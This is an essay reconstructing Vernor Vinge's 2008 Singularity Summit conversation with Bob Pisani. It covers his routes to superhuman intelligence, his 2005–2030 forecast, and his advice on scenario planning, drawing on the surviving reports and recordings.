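# Vernor Vinge at the 2008 Singularity Summit in San Jose

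## What took place in San Jose, and what record of it survives?

The Singularity Summit was an annual conference on the future of science and technology, focused mainly on machine intelligence. The third summit took place on Saturday 25 October 2008 in San Jose, California. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, opened it in an onstage conversation with Bob Pisani, a reporter for the financial news network CNBC. They discussed the technological singularity, Vinge's term for the change that follows when technology creates minds smarter than humans or people become such minds themselves.

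### Vinge and the essay of 1993

Vinge earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego. According to the biography in Locus' *Vernor Vinge* (2008), he then taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until he retired in 2000 to write full-time. He had been publishing fiction since 1965. His novella *True Names* (1981) contained one of the first detailed depictions of what later writers called cyberspace. His novels *A Fire Upon the Deep*, *A Deepness in the Sky* and *Rainbows End* each won the Hugo Award, one of science fiction's main prizes. He died in March 2024, aged 79.

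Vinge had been using the word "singularity" for a quarter of a century before San Jose. In a March 2008 interview with Orban, published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he recalled using it on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference at Carnegie Mellon University in 1982. Singularity Weblog traces its first appearance in print, in this sense, to the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) made the idea famous. Vinge presented it at the VISION-21 Symposium, held on 30 and 31 March 1993 and sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly different version that winter.

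In the essay, Vinge credits John von Neumann as a predecessor. In the 1950s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which von Neumann spoke of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, only faster. Vinge considered the superhuman mind the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed."

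His argument starts from how quickly different creatures solve problems. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each change in the real world. Humans can run the experiment in their heads, and Vinge reckoned that this lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave the human past as far behind as humans have left the lower animals. It could also build minds better than itself, in less time than people took to build it. The essay names several ways to create such a mind, through computers, networks, human-computer interfaces or biology, and Vinge drew the same conclusion for all of them, writing in the abstract, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended."

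The ability to foresee events ends along with it. People forecast with models of how the world works, and they build those models on the assumption that humans are the cleverest things in it. Vinge called the singularity a point where "our old models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had run into the problem first. They used to set the unimaginable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it within decades, so they felt "an opaque wall across the future".

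Grossman (2008), in *Will machines outsmart man?*, a report on the summit for the *Guardian*, traces the name to the gravitational singularity of a black hole. That singularity is the place where the equations stop giving usable answers, which is close to Vinge's remark about discarded models. It is often confused with the event horizon, the boundary around it from inside which no light escapes, so that nobody outside can see what happens within. Publicity for the summit used this second image when Laughing Squid (2008) described an "event horizon" in the predictability of technology. In a written reply to commentators, Vinge agreed that neither image commits him to anything infinite. He narrowed his claim to two statements: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome of a few more years of technical progress, and that progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable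 than advances of the past."

Vinge's goldfish comparison explains the word "qualitatively." In a 1997 interview, reproduced in More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he imagined bringing Mark Twain forward in a time machine. Twain would be astonished, but he would understand after a day or two of explanation. A goldfish given the same explanation "would remain permanently clueless," because it lacks the capacity to take it in. Vinge returned to the comparison in an interview with David Orban on 31 March 2008, when he remarked that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon. Accounts of his 2008 views sometimes include this remark, but he made it seven months before the summit, and no report of the San Jose conversation contains it.

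The goldfish comparison shows that gaps of this kind exist in nature, but it assumes the point in dispute, which is whether the gap between a superhuman mind and a human one would be of the same kind. Vinge's best support is a thought experiment in his 1993 essay. He imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would add up to a single human insight. If he is right, a smarter mind is more than a faster one, and humans could not close the gap by taking more time. But humans, unlike dogs, have language, writing and mathematics, so we may already be over the threshold that matters. Vinge acknowledged the limits of his argument, writing of the time just after the singularity, "I have only analogies to point to".

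Vinge told Orban that he leaned further towards the event horizon view than most people did, but added that this "may be a moot point" if humans themselves grow smarter on the way. Smarter humans might be able to see past a horizon that is opaque to people today.

### The summit

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that studied the benefits and risks of advanced AI, hosted the summit. It later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute had started the series in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. For 2008 it chose the Montgomery Theater, which the press release called "intimate". When registration opened at the end of August, *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)* (Klein, 2008) gave the limit as 500 places. The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008* later reported that the event had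 sold out.

Those 500 people paid to get in. In his announcement, *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), the Institute's research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky expected angry comments about the admission charge and explained that earlier summits had done well in the media but badly as fundraisers. According to comments beneath the announcement, the first summit, at Stanford, had cost $110,000, all of it from the Institute and its sponsors, and ticket sales in 2007 had brought in only $50,000. In 2008 donors, including Thiel, promised two dollars for every dollar of registrations. Members of the Long Now Foundation, a partner of the event, got 15% off, according to Long Now's *Singularity Summit 02008* (2008).

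The day ran from nine to five and consisted of many short talks, a new format that Yudkowsky was curious to see tried. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, argued that engineers could keep shrinking transistors on schedule until at least 2020. Cynthia Breazeal of MIT showed a robot that acted on the beliefs of the people around it, including false ones. Marshall Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks, spoke about the jobs that robots would take. The science journalist John Horgan dissented, listing fields such as nuclear fusion and gene therapy where progress had been flat. Kurzweil replied that growth turns exponential once a field becomes an information science. Grossman thought that the event had "the feel of a religious movement", and Horgan complained from the stage about rhetoric better suited to religion than to science. Most of Vinge's audience, then, already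 liked the idea of the singularity and had come to hear more about it.

### What survives of the conversation

*Singularity Summit*, the archive page of the host, MIRI, has fifteen recordings for 2008. Yudkowsky, Thiel and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Ruzena Bajcsy were on the advertised programme but do not appear in the recordings. Vinge appears once, with Pisani, in "Conversation on the Singularity". The IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha, who also spoke at the summit, called this the "opening conversation" and the highlight of the day in *Singularity Summit 2008*, a note he posted two days later (Modha, 2008).

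No known record shows that Vinge also gave a talk of his own. The single recording fits better with an interview in which he spoke at length before the questions started, although the order of the fullest report could suggest a separate talk. In that report, the blogger David Wood first relates what Vinge had to say about continuing progress, then turns to what he said "under questioning" by Pisani. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge's own list of his talks and notes, also suggests there was no separate talk, since it goes from a talk of 2007 straight to one of 2010. When Vinge did give a solo talk at a later summit, *Who's Afraid of First Movers?* (Vinge, 2012), MIRI listed it under its own title, with a transcript.

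The recording is the most important source because only it can settle Vinge's exact words. MIRI offers it as an audio file without a summary or running time. The eight-hour day had fifteen items, which comes to about half an hour each, less with breaks, so the conversation was probably no longer than that unless the organisers gave the opening extra time. It is unclear from the title whether the two men discussed how superhuman intelligence might arise, when, or how fast. Hertling picked out the conversation from a list of summit talks that the Institute had posted with videos, so a video existed as well.

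A transcript of the conversation should exist too. Volunteers responded to that list, *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, with offers of help, and one agreed to transcribe the conversation and three other 2008 talks by 1 December 2011. On 6 December the volunteer reported finishing on time, but MIRI's page links no transcript for any of the four. Careless filing seems a likelier explanation than the volunteer failing to deliver, because the page also lacks transcripts for six talks from the 2009 summit that another volunteer reported finishing. One transcriber in the discussion had already complained of sending in a text that never appeared.

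Most of the written evidence comes from *The Singularity will go mainstream* (Wood, 2008), which Wood posted the day after the summit. It covers two of the three subjects, routes and dates, but not speed. On routes, Wood reports what Vinge said about the many people who advance the singularity without meaning to. On dates, he gives Vinge's forecast and some advice on planning.

Wood was sympathetic to the summit. Two months earlier, in *anticipating the singularity* (2008), he had looked forward to it as a place to discuss whether people could steer the outcome, and he was halfway through Vinge's *Rainbows End* when he heard Vinge speak. His enthusiasm shows in at least one place, where he wrote that Modha's laboratory had simulated "an entire rat brain". Grossman describes a model on the scale of a rat's cortex, with 55 million neurons, and adds that Modha did not suggest the team had made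 a rat brain. This discrepancy is a reason to be a little wary of Wood's paraphrases. His main passage on Vinge's view of progress seems to be one, since it has no quotation marks.

Wood's direct quotations are easier to trust, because one of them can be checked. He quotes Vinge repeating a remark by the roboticist Hans Moravec, "It's not a singularity if you are riding the curve." Vinge had told Orban in March, in slightly different words, that Moravec said this to him at the 1982 conference. Wood could not have taken the quotation from the transcript of that conversation, because Orban published it sixteen years later. The match suggests that Wood took good notes, at least of the lines that struck him.

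Grossman's article is independent of Wood and has much less on Vinge. It covers the date of the singularity and what might prevent it, but again has nothing on speed. The opening description of machine intelligence taking off "near-vertically" is Grossman's account of what the audience was waiting for, not a remark by Vinge. It is also unclear which of Vinge's views in the article come from the stage. The claim that he "has always put the date at 2030" is too neat, since the 1993 essay gave a range of years. The article is more useful on Pisani, who marvelled at "how intelligent a human being in front of a connected computer is". Pisani has no other item in the archive, so the remark quite likely comes from the conversation with Vinge. If so, the two of them touched on intelligence amplification, which means using technology to raise human intelligence instead of building a separate machine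 mind.

The other surviving records contain little detail. Modha's note records where the conversation fell in the day and praises it highly, but does not mention any of the three subjects. An attendee's blog post, *Singularity Summit* (2008), introduces a clip of Vinge proposing a "Vinge Test" for human-level AI to replace the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its conversation from a person's. The post does not describe the new test or make clear whether Vinge explained it on stage or in a corridor. The Daily Grail repeats seven lessons that another site, Singularity Hub, drew from the day, but none of them comes from Vinge.

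None of these reports mentions the speed of the change. That is weak evidence that the subject never came up, because Wood gave Vinge only two paragraphs and a borrowed quotation, and a half-hour talk covers much more than that. Vinge did have views on the subject that year. In March he had discussed with Orban the possibility that the whole transition might take about a hundred hours.

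## By what routes did Vinge expect superhuman intelligence to arise?

Vinge told the San Jose audience that hundreds of thousands of people were already bringing the singularity closer, most without realising it. According to Wood, he meant people in many industries around the world who were improving whatever they worked on, such as human-computer interfaces. They had no common plan and did the work for its "enormous incremental economic plus".

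Wood may have chosen those words, but the idea is certainly Vinge's. In lecture notes written two years later, Vinge (2010) listed several routes to the singularity and remarked that they involved "hundreds of thousands of serious researchers", many of whom did not know they were part of the enterprise.

### Progress without a plan

Suppose a company makes a slightly better search tool. Customers pay for it this year, so the company earns its money back whether or not anyone ever builds a superhuman mind. Engineers elsewhere use the tool to design next year's chips and software a little faster. A moon landing needs a sponsor who will pay for years before seeing a result, but here each step pays for itself, so nobody has to believe in a superhuman mind, or even have heard of the idea, for the work to continue.

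This makes the process hard to stop, because no single organization controls it. A government that wanted to block every route would have to forbid things its citizens want, such as better screens and faster networks, and would give its rivals an advantage. In the 1993 essay Vinge argued that the economic, military and even artistic benefits of automation are so compelling that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first." He told Orban in March 2008 that suppressing a technology usually leaves it in the hands of elites or the military, with self-appointed experts doing the planning.

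The argument works best for small, scattered improvements. It is weaker if the last steps require a large, expensive project, which a government can find and regulate. In 2026, a few companies build the most capable AI systems this way, deliberately and in enormous data centres. A ban is still difficult because countries are rivals, but no longer because hundreds of thousands of people don't know what they are contributing to.

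Vinge also considered how the singularity might fail to happen in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), a set of lecture notes. He suggested, as a counterpart to Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each doubling of the hardware would then add the same amount to what the software could do, even though the tenth doubling takes 512 times as much extra hardware as the first. Customers would eventually stop buying new hardware, and the money for further improvements would run out. Vinge listed weak demand for new hardware among the symptoms to watch for.

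### Five routes

In 1993 Vinge named four routes: artificial intelligence, computer networks that "wake up", intimate human-computer interfaces, and biology. By 2005 he had added a fifth, which he called fine-grained distributed systems and later "Digital Gaia". All five appear in *Signs of the Singularity*, an essay he published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* four months before the summit.

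In the AI route, researchers build a computer as intelligent as a human, and Vinge thought there was "little doubt" that they could build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. He expected many false starts with the software, so he thought that self-aware machines would probably arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain, and that researchers might be surprised when one of their adjustments finally worked.

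On the network route, people and machines together form the superhuman mind. Vinge's early example was Usenet, a worldwide system of online discussion groups. System administrators used it to solve each other's problems, and he believed that the computer systems of 1993 would have collapsed under their own complexity without this "group mind". More users, faster connections and larger archives would make the combination more capable, until it deserved to count as a superhuman being. Vinge conceded in 2008 that people might never agree on whether this had happened, since there might be no explicit sign of a superhuman being. By 2010 he had also noticed that the human side is limited to a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow. If so, the human share of the group mind would shrink as the whole improved.

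The third route is a closer connection between a computer and a single user. Vinge thought in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. In 2008 he imagined a display in the wearer's field of view, connected to internet search and modelling software, that would give the wearer "a kind of synthetic intuition" about the surroundings.

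The next step would be a direct link to the brain. Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay that even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus. Tapping the optic nerve might give about a million bits per second, but surgeons would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a new channel without giving up an old one would be harder still, because an adult brain has no circuits to receive it. Vinge therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the connection.

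Vinge also thought biology could raise intelligence with little help from computers, by directly improving how the brain works. He predicted that drugs to enhance the intellect would cause more trouble than drugs for athletes. He said less about how this route would work than about any of the others, and he left it off his list in 2010.

In the Digital Gaia scenario, superhuman intelligence would arise from a network of the cheap microprocessors inside ordinary products. In *Talk for USENIX'05* (Vinge, 2005), notes for a talk to computer professionals, Vinge imagined that every object could identify and locate itself and communicate with its neighbours. Objects could relay messages around the world, and reality would become "its own database". With enough sensors, processors and moving parts, the network itself might count as superhuman, though Vinge thought it would be "nothing like human."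 The economic incentive to embed chips is very strong, since they make most goods cheaper. This worried Vinge, because a civilisation that puts the same kind of chip in everything can lose everything at once. He thought people ignore a catastrophic risk that nobody can quantify as long as the rewards keep growing.

Vinge explains how the parts of a network or of Digital Gaia would communicate, but not why their communication would produce thought. A telephone exchange connects millions of intelligent people without being intelligent itself. The AI route also had a gap, since nobody in 2008 knew how to write the software, but AI researchers were working on that problem directly.

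### How much does it help to have five?

Vinge considered the number of routes one of the strongest reasons to expect the singularity, because if one failed, others might still work. He made this argument in response to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that computation might be the wrong metaphor for what brains do. Vinge admitted that a profound mistake about the nature of thought could be a "showstopper", but said the relevant research covers far more than formal computation.

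This argument is stronger if the routes can fail separately. As an illustration, assume that each of five routes has a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, if they are independent, and 20% if they all succeed or fail together. Vinge's routes are somewhere in between. He said in 1993 that AI, networks and interfaces all depend largely on better computer hardware, and Digital Gaia obviously does too. A long stall in hardware would therefore hurt every route except biology, the one he described least.

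It is unclear which route Vinge thought would produce superhuman intelligence first. In 1993 he called intelligence amplification (IA) "a much easier road" than pure AI, and wrote that the Internet "may run us into the Singularity before anything else." He cut that prediction from a revised version of the essay, though he still said that the Internet was making the fastest progress. Stewart Brand's account of Vinge's 2007 talk to the Long Now Foundation, *Non-Singularity scenarios*, puts AI first. It reports Vinge as saying that AIs would drive the change once they had become "self-educating and self-empowering".

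In June 2008 Vinge expected "some combination" of all five routes, but Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* presented them only as separate possibilities. Wood doesn't mention Vinge ranking them in San Jose. The rest of the programme was similarly mixed. The recordings on MIRI's page include Ben Goertzel on an open-source AI project, Nova Spivack on an "emerging global brain" and Pete Estep on connecting brains to external devices.

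### The case for amplifying humans

Vinge gave two kinds of reason for taking intelligence amplification (IA) seriously. One was that evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain, so building on that brain ought to be easier than working out what humans are and then making machines with all the same qualities.

This has held up poorly, because engineers did not need to understand the mind to build capable AI. They could train large networks on examples and let the training find the solution. The brain is also awkward to build on, partly because engineers can't retry a failed procedure on a patient within hours, as they can with a program. In the same issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, John Horgan pointed out that surgeons have to insert electrodes through holes drilled in the skull, which risks infection and brain damage. He also quoted Andrew Schwartz, whose monkeys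 had learned to control robotic arms through brain implants, as saying that no one had any idea how memories are encoded.

The other reason was safety, which Vinge explained in the Accelerating Change notes. If researchers grow more intelligent along with their inventions, they can keep up as events approach the runaway stage. He admitted that this might not slow anything down, but someone would at least be able to think about what was happening. The Internet would also let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow developments and offer advice. On the AI route, by contrast, a small team might be the only people who understood the system, and they might not understand it for long.

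Vinge's friend Mike Gannis thought IA was the route people should fear. In Vinge's paraphrase, humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains, and machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. Gannis added that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only one person to go first, and patted himself on the chest. Vinge agreed with everything except the last part. He had raised the same worry in 1993, when one of his reviewers remarked that IA for individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

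In reply, Vinge wrote that nobody can ban secret military research on intelligence amplification (IA), so society should strongly encourage public research alongside it. He added that as many people as possible should benefit, since humanity as a whole is "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom" and technology can draw on that wisdom a little at a time.

Both replies leave the aggression in place but propose spreading power widely enough that no single aggressive person can use it unopposed, roughly as constitutions do. This can work if the enhanced people can restrain one another and nobody gets far ahead, but it works badly for weapons that one person can use against everybody. Vinge seems to have seen the difficulty. In 2010 he wrote that abrupt, extreme IA would not be especially safe, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but that IA could also proceed gradually.

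But Gannis's argument doesn't show that machines are safer. A mind without evolved aggression may also lack evolved sympathy, and it can do harm in pursuit of a goal without any hostility. Its makers are also still human. Vinge argued in 1993 that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition between people would favour the dangerous versions. Today's leading AI systems also aren't really designed from scratch in Gannis's sense, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which reflects evolved human traits, including aggression.

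### Riding the curve

Hans Moravec thought that humans who became more intelligent along the way would still be able to understand the change. In San Jose, Wood heard Vinge repeat Moravec's remark that there is no singularity for someone who rides the curve, and that Moravec meant to ride it himself. In the longer version that Vinge gave Orban, Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", and said that a participant would find the transition smooth and understand quite clearly what was going on.

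Moravec is right that what is intelligible depends on the observer. A goldfish cannot follow a conversation, but one that slowly grew into a human might understand every stage of its education. His point refutes the claim that nobody could ever understand the world after the singularity.

Much of Vinge's argument survives, though. People can ride the curve only if the route to superhuman intelligence enhances them too, as IA does and a separate machine mind does not. The curve also has to be slow enough for them to keep up, and Orban objected that human adaptability is finite. Those who cannot or will not be enhanced remain in the goldfish's position. Even those who keep up would understand the future only once they reached it, so Moravec could no more describe it in 1982 than Vinge could. This preserves Vinge's "event horizon" claim about prediction but gives up the stronger claim that the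 future will be opaque to everyone in it.

A mind that keeps growing may also not remain the same person. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a mind that lives indefinitely must keep growing, and he wondered what fellow-feeling the later mind could have "with the soul that it was originally". If it has very little, the mind that understands the new world would be Moravec's successor rather than Moravec himself.

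Pete Estep told the same summit that he wanted to go in this direction. He had founded the Innerspace Foundation to develop two-way communication between the mind and external storage devices, on the grounds that human learning is slow and human memory faulty. Estep called himself a singularity agnostic and said it was beyond his intellectual powers to decide whether a singularity was feasible within 20 years. He hoped for "AI+BCI", or AI joined to a brain-computer interface, instead of a very powerful machine on its own. This reminded Wood of Moravec. Estep's preference is not evidence that the combined route will come first, though, and a better memory alone would not make anyone superhuman. Most of the extra intelligence would have to come from the AI, and it is unclear what the human would still contribute. Vinge later paraphrased a possible answer from the writer David Brin, that the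 computer would supply the processing power and the organic part would supply desires and goals.

### The routes in 2026

AI is now far ahead of the other routes. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics and do a growing share of the research behind their successors. Brain implants let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, but they do not make healthy people more intelligent, and no drug comes close to what Vinge had in mind. Embedded chips are everywhere, but they mostly send data to central servers and show no sign of becoming collectively intelligent.

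The mild form of IA has succeeded, since a person with an AI assistant can do much that the same person could not do alone. But the partnership may not last. In 1993 Vinge proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, to see whether they could beat either alone. For a time they could, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds very little. The network route has also mattered, because the machines learned from text that billions of people put on the Internet, which fits Vinge's expectation that the routes would combine.

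## When did Vinge expect it, and how did Vinge say to plan for it?

Wood reports that when Pisani questioned him in San Jose, Vinge stuck to his old forecast that the singularity would happen by 2030, "barring major human disasters". Vinge also warned that technology was improving too fast for anyone to predict the future with much certainty. "Classic trendline analysis is seriously doomed," he said, so planners should compare scenarios instead, and more forecasters should read science fiction.

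It is a little odd to hear both from the same person. Most people arrive at a date like 2030 by extending a trend, and Vinge had arrived at his the same way.

### What Vinge actually forecast

The 1993 essay contains two claims that later accounts tend to merge. In the abstract, Vinge wrote that within thirty years, or by 2023, people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". In the body he went further and said he believed it would actually be created in that time. He then noted the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. To keep his own prediction from being pushed back indefinitely, Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

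The year 2030 was originally the end of a range, seven years after the date Vinge thought likely. He never gave a probability for "surprised". If he meant a 10% chance on either side of the range, he was giving an 80% chance to a 25-year window, which is a much weaker claim than "the singularity will happen in 2030".

Vinge kept to his forecast for a long time. In *IEEE Spectrum* four months before the summit, he stood by 2030, "assuming we avoid showstopping catastrophes", which is nearly the condition he gave Pisani. He also told the magazine *h+* that he would be surprised if the singularity hadn't happened by then, according to Reason's *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity and the End of Humanity*. In *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), he wrote that his friends now asked him whether the singularity was on schedule, and he answered by repeating his full range of 2005 to 2030.

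Vinge's forecast assumed that civilisation would avoid disaster, and this condition lowers the overall probability of a singularity more than it seems to. He regularly called the singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome, and he took the catastrophes seriously. As an example with invented numbers, if he gave a 90% chance of a singularity by 2030 without a disaster, and a 25% chance of a disaster, his overall probability would be about 68%.

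### The trend behind the date

Vinge wrote in 1993 that his date rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Predicting a year from that trend requires an estimate of how far computers are from matching the brain, and experts disagreed enormously about this. At a workshop held by the supercomputer company Thinking Machines in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would catch up in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032, which is very close to the range Vinge chose. Another minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than generally believed, and that computers might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

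The date when hardware would match the brain depended on a fact about neurons that nobody had established. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which gives a date around 2007. A ten-billionfold increase takes about 33 doublings, or fifty years, which gives 2042. In that case, Vinge doubted that the trend would last long enough, because engineers would need smarter and smarter design software to keep improving the chips, so hardware might never match the brain.

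### Why trendlines fail

Wood records only a short version of Vinge's reasoning, that rapid improvement in technology makes the future hard to predict. Vinge came closest to a fuller explanation in the Locus interview, published two months after the summit, where he recommended Nassim Nicholas Taleb's book *The Black Swan*. Taleb separates "Mediocristan", where ordinary statistics work, as they do for people's heights, from "Extremistan", where one event can outweigh everything in the record, as with the effects of inventions. Vinge added that the more artifice and intelligence are at play, the deeper one is in Extremistan, which would make technology one of the worst subjects for extrapolating from past trends.

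Vinge's novel *Rainbows End* features a project to digitise a library by shredding the books. During the roughly five years he spent writing it, he learned that Google had started to digitise libraries, and he had to add a conversation in which one character thinks this has already been done and another explains why the project still matters. Yet in the same interview he called the novel an "entirely straightforward extrapolation of a number of trends".

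In the *Spectrum* essay, Vinge wrote that using trends for outright forecasting "is asking for embarrassment", but that a couple of them "at least raise the possibility" of a singularity. These are life's long tendency towards greater complexity and the exponential improvement of hardware. This position is reasonable, but in 1993 he had used the hardware trend to pick the years for his forecast.

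Still, the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Jim Fruchterman, a technology entrepreneur whom *IEEE Spectrum* asked for comment, observed that futurists are better at projecting simple measures such as Moore's law than changes in human society. Vinge's date needed only a simple measure and a guess about software. A superhuman mind would disrupt the trends that businesses and governments plan by, such as wages, prices and demand for products. If the hardware trend does lead to such a mind by 2030, nobody can extend those other trends past that point, so the warning partly follows from the forecast.

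The guess about software is the weak part of the forecast, because a chart of chip performance can't show whether anyone will work out what to do with the chips.

### Planning with scenarios

In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), Vinge had advised his audience not to accept any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. Instead, they should work out several credible futures, decide what the early symptoms of each would be, and watch for them. Someone who recognises a future early can take advantage of it, or perhaps prevent it. His example was the founders of the Global Business Network, a consultancy that grew partly out of scenario work at Shell, where planners had thought through a sharp rise in the oil price before the shock of 1973.

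He then based three of his own four scenarios on what might happen to Moore's law. Exponential growth can collapse, leaving a world where the machines stop. It can level off, leaving a world that runs on old software forever. Or it can continue long enough to produce the singularity. The fourth scenario, "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", doesn't correspond to any of these curves. Vinge admitted that the method doesn't cover every surprise, and hoped only that it would leave people more flexible than "betting the farm on one vision of the future".

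In San Jose, the economist James Miller described people who do bet on one vision. In Wood's summary of the talk, those who expect a paradise in 20 or 30 years will avoid dangerous activities and long-term investments, and won't spend years learning a foreign language if technology will soon make the effort pointless. If the date is wrong, they reach old age without savings or a foreign language. A scenario planner would look for choices that turn out tolerably whether or not the singularity comes, such as saving somewhat less or learning the language for pleasure.

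Science fiction is useful here because writers have to decide how people live. In a world with cheap sensors everywhere, for example, a novelist has to decide who reads the data, which a graph can leave out. Vinge attached novels to his scenarios in 2005 for this purpose. But writers choose futures that make good stories, and a vivid future can feel more probable than it is. Fiction also helps mainly with the years before the singularity, since Vinge thought writers could see past it no better than other people.

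Vinge told Orban in March 2008 that he hesitated to talk about planning because nobody knows which things are most dangerous, or when. He thought this uncertainty could paralyse some people and turn others into "fanatical suppressionists".

### A future in which the software fails

In the scenario that most tests Vinge's own date, hardware keeps improving for a while but software does not keep up. This scenario is based on a law Vinge proposed in 2005, under which software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware.

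As a formula, this is E = k log₁₀ H, where E is the effectiveness of the software, H is the power of the hardware and k is a constant. If H is measured in operations per second, software on a machine that performs a billion (10⁹) has an effectiveness of 9k. A machine a thousand times more powerful raises that to 12k, an improvement of one third. The next thousandfold gain raises it to 15k, an improvement of one quarter, and the one after that to 18k. Doubling the software's effectiveness therefore takes a billion times the hardware power. Vinge did not specify units, and other units would change these proportions, but each thousandfold gain would still add 3k.

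*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) described how such a world would come about. Companies attempt larger projects to use the new hardware, and some fail so badly that money cannot disguise it. Automation projects fail too. A bug in a fully automatic flight control system could send a dozen aircraft to the same point, whereas human controllers occasionally let two collide. Demand for faster chips disappears, and Moore's law ends although no physical barrier is in sight. Research on new materials then stagnates, partly for lack of better computers. Data storage improves longest because it is simple and regular, so people have superb entertainment and huge databases that no software can use properly. Vinge called this the "Age of Failed Dreams", and pictured nerds in old-folks' homes in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

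Vinge saw three ways for history to continue from there. In one, environmental stress drives nations back to nuclear confrontation, and civilisation ends in a "bad afternoon". In another, the population settles at around three billion and education brings a long golden age. In the last, disasters and recoveries follow one another for thousands of years. Brand reports that Vinge considered these cycles the most probable of the three, though in his own notes Vinge said only that they were much more plausible than the golden age. He therefore advised reducing the risk of nuclear war, studying how to prolong healthy life, and making it at least ten times cheaper to reach orbit, so that people can found settlements that would survive a catastrophe on Earth. Planning on this scale makes sense only if the singularity does not happen, because otherwise nobody can say what the plans would be for.

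The symptoms have not appeared. In 2026 companies are buying chips for AI about as fast as factories can make them. The law itself has some support, though. On many tests, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train an AI model has added a roughly similar number of points, which fits a logarithm. But Vinge's scenario also requires the extra points to be worth little, and customers have found them very valuable. A few more points can separate a program that makes suggestions from one that finishes the job. Researchers have also kept finding better training methods, which get more out of the same hardware.

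### Other dates around the summit

Intel's Justin Rattner was more cautious than Vinge about the date, although he was in charge of the technology it depended on. He had said at an Intel forum in August 2008 that the gap between human and machine intelligence would close by 2050, and the summit's press release used the remark. No report shows him repeating it in San Jose, where he talked about chips. According to the digest in the Daily Grail, he promised at least ten more years of Moore's law and computers at least a thousand times as powerful. Even with that hardware, 2030 could be too early if the main difficulty is software.

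John Horgan attacked the idea of exponential progress. His list of fields with flat progress included fusion, gene therapy, infectious diseases, mental illness and the "war on cancer" that President Nixon had declared. Kurzweil conceded the point for some technologies, but argued that medicine was becoming an information science too. He showed the graphs from his 2005 book, extended from about 2002 to 2007, and the curves had kept rising.

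Five more years of data is good evidence about computing, but not against Horgan's point, which was about results. The cost of reading a genome can fall exponentially while patients' outcomes improve slowly, because a drug must still go through years of trials.

Kurzweil's example of solar power shows the other risk, that a forecast based on a real trend can still get the date badly wrong. The Daily Grail reported him as saying that solar production had doubled every year for 20 years and was eight doublings, or about ten years, from supplying nearly all the world's energy. The report contains an error, since 20 yearly doublings would be a millionfold increase. The ten-year forecast failed. Solar capacity grew about thirtyfold over the next decade, or five doublings, and in 2018 solar panels produced only around 2% of the world's electricity.

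Kurzweil also uses "singularity" for a later event than Vinge does. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil expects AI to do everything a human can by 2029, but reserves the word for 2045, when he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Vinge's 2030 should therefore be compared with Kurzweil's 2029, which makes their forecasts much closer than the usual contrast between 2030 and 2045 suggests.

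The sceptics in *IEEE Spectrum* that June expected a much longer wait. Rodney Brooks strongly suspected that truly intelligent machines would not arrive before 2030. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that the singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries.

### How would anyone know?

Vinge apparently had a test for whether the Singularity had arrived, the "Vinge Test", which the attendee described in the blog post as "more practical by far" than the Turing test. The clip has disappeared from the post, and no known written account explains the test. If Vinge described it on stage, MIRI's recording of the conversation should include it.

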